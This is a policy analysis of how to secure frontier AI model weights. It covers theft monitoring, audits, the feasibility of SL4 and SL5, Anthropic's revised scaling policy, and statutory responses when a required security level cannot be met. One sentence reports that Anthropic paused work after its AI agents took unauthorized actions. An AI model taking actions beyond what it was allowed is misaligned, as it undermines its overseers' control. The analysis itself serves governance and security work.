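Monitoring is most useful when theft is slow. If transfers are limited to one megabyte per second, an attacker who goes unnoticed for a day gets about 86 gigabytes, or 9% of a one-terabyte file. An inspector can measure how well the monitoring works by having testers copy a harmless file of the same size and timing the response. Anthropic also planned to install fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any access is a strong warning.

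A lack of known thefts is a weak reason to exempt a developer from these requirements, because stealing weights leaves the original in place and the developer may not notice. Suppose half of all developers have good security, with a 5% yearly chance of theft, half have poor security, with a 20% chance, and developers notice one theft in four. In a given year, about 99% of the well-protected developers and 95% of the others will have no recorded theft. A clean year therefore raises the chance that a developer has good security from 50% to only 51%. After ten clean years, it is still only about 60%. A developer with poor monitoring will also notice fewer thefts, which makes its record look better.

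### Few standards and no public results

Auditors do not yet have an agreed method for any of this. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier attack testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits and tests, and Irregular helped design the interviews. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking might still favor Irregular's business, but auditors do seem to lack an agreed method.

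Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same gap in OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework, which relies on a network of private assessors that does not exist yet. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent. Khan also points out that OpenAI's proposed government evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. If security inspections worked the same way, developers would pass by default whenever the agency had too few staff to inspect them on time, so an overdue inspection should never count as a pass.

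No developer appears to have published an outside assessment of its weight security in 2025 or 2026 with a stated scope and result. The nearest examples are from Anthropic. It commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that restrain the company's own models, but the report is the company's own account.

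METR's November review of Anthropic's work on automated research is a better model for publication. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A published security assessment could follow the same terms. It should give the level tested, the sites covered, the testers' budget and starting access, whether they reached the weights, and how soon anyone noticed them, but it can leave out how they got in.

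### Whether anyone can provide SL4 or SL5

SL5 is not available today. RAND judged it impossible in 2024, and the draft SL5 standard aims for 2028 or 2029. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite, also considers it out of reach for now. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can "both fully utilize and defend" frontier systems against the top operations of the most capable states. Whether a level is attainable depends partly on what the developer wants to do with the weights, because an encrypted file in a disconnected vault is much easier to protect than a model that thousands of people are using.

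There is less evidence about SL4. RAND did not judge it impossible, but its experts disagreed about what SL4 should contain, and no developer appears to have shown publicly that it meets that level. Nevo estimates that the United States is years from protecting AI systems against hostile states, which also suggests that SL4 is not common practice. Drafters should treat SL5 as unavailable and SL4 as unproven. Schedule B requires at most SL4, but even that could be more than any developer can provide when a model crosses the threshold.

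### How Anthropic changed its approach

Anthropic faced this problem with its own rules before any legislature did. It described its 2025 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do, including security at roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models.

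Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

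In its announcement, Anthropic also blamed ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation. It could have kept the old structure by defining its higher ASLs loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. ASLs now cover only current safeguards, so for future models Appendix B of the new policy requires an argument from the developer that covers specified attackers, instead of a list of controls.

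Anthropic still promises to act in three situations that depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model in this table is one that crosses its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
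| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover the most likely case. If two competitors are close behind and one of them has poor security, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so it has not promised to delay anything.

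Later versions kept this structure. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even outside the listed situations. In version 3.4, from July, it kept that point and wrote that it would "strongly consider" such a pause to make its models safer. Neither version restores the old commitment. Readers relying on version 3.4 may want to check whether Anthropic has replaced it.

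### GovAI and the critics

GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. GovAI became more positive after a closer reading. The old pledge had an exception in a footnote, which by the second version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it thinks an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also values the new public risk reports, although Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

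GovAI makes two criticisms of Anthropic that matter for legislation. It thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on what competitors do, such as a minimum budget or staffing level for its safety goals. It also argues that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky defends the change in *responsible scaling policy v3* on the grounds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Both accounts can be true, and a statute can avoid the dispute by putting its exceptions in the main text, so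 everyone can see how firm the rule is.

### What the change means for a legal rule

Critics of fixed links can argue that if a company founded on safety would not keep one, governments will not either. Supporters can answer that competition created the pressure to drop the link, and that a law binding every developer would remove that pressure.

Anthropic's record gives some support to each side. The old policy worked at ASL-3, where Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build stronger safeguards at a reasonable cost. But Anthropic replaced the policy before reaching the higher levels, whose requirements it expected to be very hard to meet alone.

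A calculation shows why acting alone is unattractive. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and a thief needs only one of the models. Each model has an independent 20% chance of being stolen each year, which SL4 would cut to 5%.

| Developers with SL4 | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One | 61% |
| Four | 35% |
| All five | 23% |

A developer that upgrades alone pays the full cost and lowers the total risk by only six percentage points. If all five upgrade, the risk falls by about 45 points. This favors a common rule, but a national rule would still leave the risk at 35% if the fifth developer is abroad and ignores it.

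Requiring a security level by law also doesn't make it achievable. If SL4 turns out to be impossible, every developer will have the same reason to lobby for an exception, so the pressure to relax the requirement will shift from the company's board to the legislature. Officials could quietly give in by defining OC4 attackers as weaker than they are, much as Anthropic could have defined its higher ASLs loosely. The statute should therefore specify in advance what happens when a developer can't provide the required level.

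### The possible responses

| Response | Safety | Competition | Foreign rivals outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Prevents more dangerous checkpoints but leaves existing ones exposed | The developer loses its lead | Can catch up |
| Restrict use | Reduces the number of copies and connections | The developer loses revenue but can keep working | Gain customers |
| Isolate copies | Makes remote theft much harder | The developer loses all use of the model for a time | Gain time but find it harder to steal the model |
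| Delete copies | Ends the risk from those copies | The developer loses its investment | Gain time and have nothing to steal |
| Time-limited waiver | Leaves the weights exposed for a known period | Costs little, but is unfair to developers that prepared | Gain little in the market but keep a chance to steal |
| Fine | Helps only if the developer could meet the level | Hurts small companies most | Gain little |
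| Government help | Gives strong protection, but only after years | Favors whoever gets the help | Gain little, because domestic developers can keep working |

### Stopping and restricting

Developers have shown they can survive short pauses. OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, and Anthropic paused some training and evaluations around the start of September after finding that its AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

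On November 30 Anthropic announced another delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that it was meant to give researchers time to develop new protections, and that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend it if progress by January is not good enough. News reports describe the delay differently. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a training delay, while Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases. The difference matters for weight security because a training delay keeps more dangerous weights from being created, while a release delay leaves the finished weights on the company's servers. An order under a weight security law should specify which activity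 must stop.

These pauses lasted weeks, but a facility for SL5 could take years to build. A rival six months behind would overtake a developer that stopped for three years. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei instead wants laws that slow development, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

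That objection is weaker for a model whose weights a rival can steal. If the chance of theft is 20% a year, a rival has about a 49% chance of getting the model within three years without paying to train it. Continuing to train may therefore give the rival a better model instead of preserving the developer's lead. A long stop makes sense mainly when theft is likely and the rival could not soon build an equally dangerous model itself.

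Restricting use is less drastic. The developer could run the model at one well-protected site, for a small staff, with no outside customers. That would give an attacker fewer ways in, but it would not raise the developer's security from SL3 to SL4.

### Isolating or deleting copies

When a developer cannot meet the required level, taking the weights offline is the best immediate response because it can be done in days and reversed later. An offline copy still needs guards, since an insider could carry off the storage device.

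Deletion is permanent, so the agency should order it only for a copy that the developer can't isolate safely or no longer needs. Deletion is also hard to verify. An inspector can check the records of past copies and watch the developer wipe its drives, but can't prove that nobody kept another copy.

### Waivers

The earlier draft would not let a developer keep using an unprotected model merely to avoid commercial losses, because the developer could have had the protection ready in time. That reasoning fails if nobody could have been ready. A waiver is then easier to justify, but it still raises the risk of theft. Using the earlier figures, running a model at SL3 instead of SL4 for six months adds about 7.5 percentage points to that risk. The agency should publish this estimate with each waiver to make clear that a waiver does not mean the model is safe.

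A waiver should last no more than six months, not renew automatically, and require the strongest protection the developer can provide. The agency should refuse a waiver to a developer that started its upgrade late. Otherwise, the companies that prepared would have spent money for nothing, and the next company would have a reason to delay its upgrade.

### Fines

A fine works when the developer could have met the level but chose not to. It has to exceed the money saved by not complying, divided by the chance of getting caught. If SL4 costs $500 million a year and inspectors catch half of all violations, a yearly fine must be more than $1 billion. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that.

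A fine cannot make a developer comply with a security level that is impossible to meet. If the developer continues anyway, the fine becomes a fee for running an unprotected model, which the richest companies could pay but smaller ones could not, so the smaller ones would have to stop.

### Government help and the sprint toward SL5

Nevo gives an economic reason for spending public money on security. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it will buy too little security. If a theft would cause $33 billion of harm and the developer would bear $1 billion of that, cutting the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points is worth about $5 billion to society but only $150 million to the developer. The developer would not spend $500 million on SL4 unless the law required it or somebody else shared the cost.

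The proposed sprint would take two to three years of coordinated government work. Agencies would adapt anti-tamper technology for commercial chips, help vet staff and share intelligence about attackers. The government would own the full-scale data centers and operate them through public-private partnerships similar to the national laboratories. The earlier pilot sites would run models but not pretrain them, so the sprint could protect a finished model before it could help a developer train the next one.

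Government-owned secure sites are the only response that could eventually provide the missing security level without stopping the work. They would take time to build, cost tens of billions of dollars, and give power to whoever allocates space. An official could, for example, give a favored company the first site. The law should allocate space according to how dangerous each model is and charge developers for using it. It should also bar officials from using the weights just because the government owns the building.

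### An order of steps for an unmet level

A statute could combine these responses as follows:

> (a) A developer that cannot provide the required level shall notify the agency within two days and take the weights offline within five days.
>
> (b) The agency may permit limited use for up to six months if no developer can yet provide the required level and the applicant began its upgrade on time. The applicant shall use the strongest protection available and shall not train the model further.
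>
> (c) The agency may renew the permit only after an outside attack test. It shall publish the reasons for each permit and the estimated increase in the chance of theft.
>
> (d) A developer that could have provided the required level but did not shall pay three times the cost it avoided.
>
> (e) The government shall offer places in any secure facility it owns to the most dangerous models first, and shall charge for those places.

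Most lobbying would target paragraph (b). To limit this, the statute could require the agency to find that no developer can meet the level, not just that it is too expensive for the applicant. If one developer reached SL4, all its competitors would then lose the exception, so each company would have a reason to get there first.

### Developers outside the rule

The government can apply the same requirements to any developer that sells in its market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does with its duties for general-purpose models. That would cover foreign companies that want American or European customers, but not state laboratories or companies that sell only in their own countries. Inspectors would also need a foreign government's permission to test a site abroad.

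Amodei favors keeping export controls on China while coordinating with it on AI safety. An agreement on weight security would be hard to reach, because each government would have to let outsiders check the systems it most wants to keep secret from them. As a first step, the two governments could exchange standards for audits and attack tests without having to prove that they meet them.
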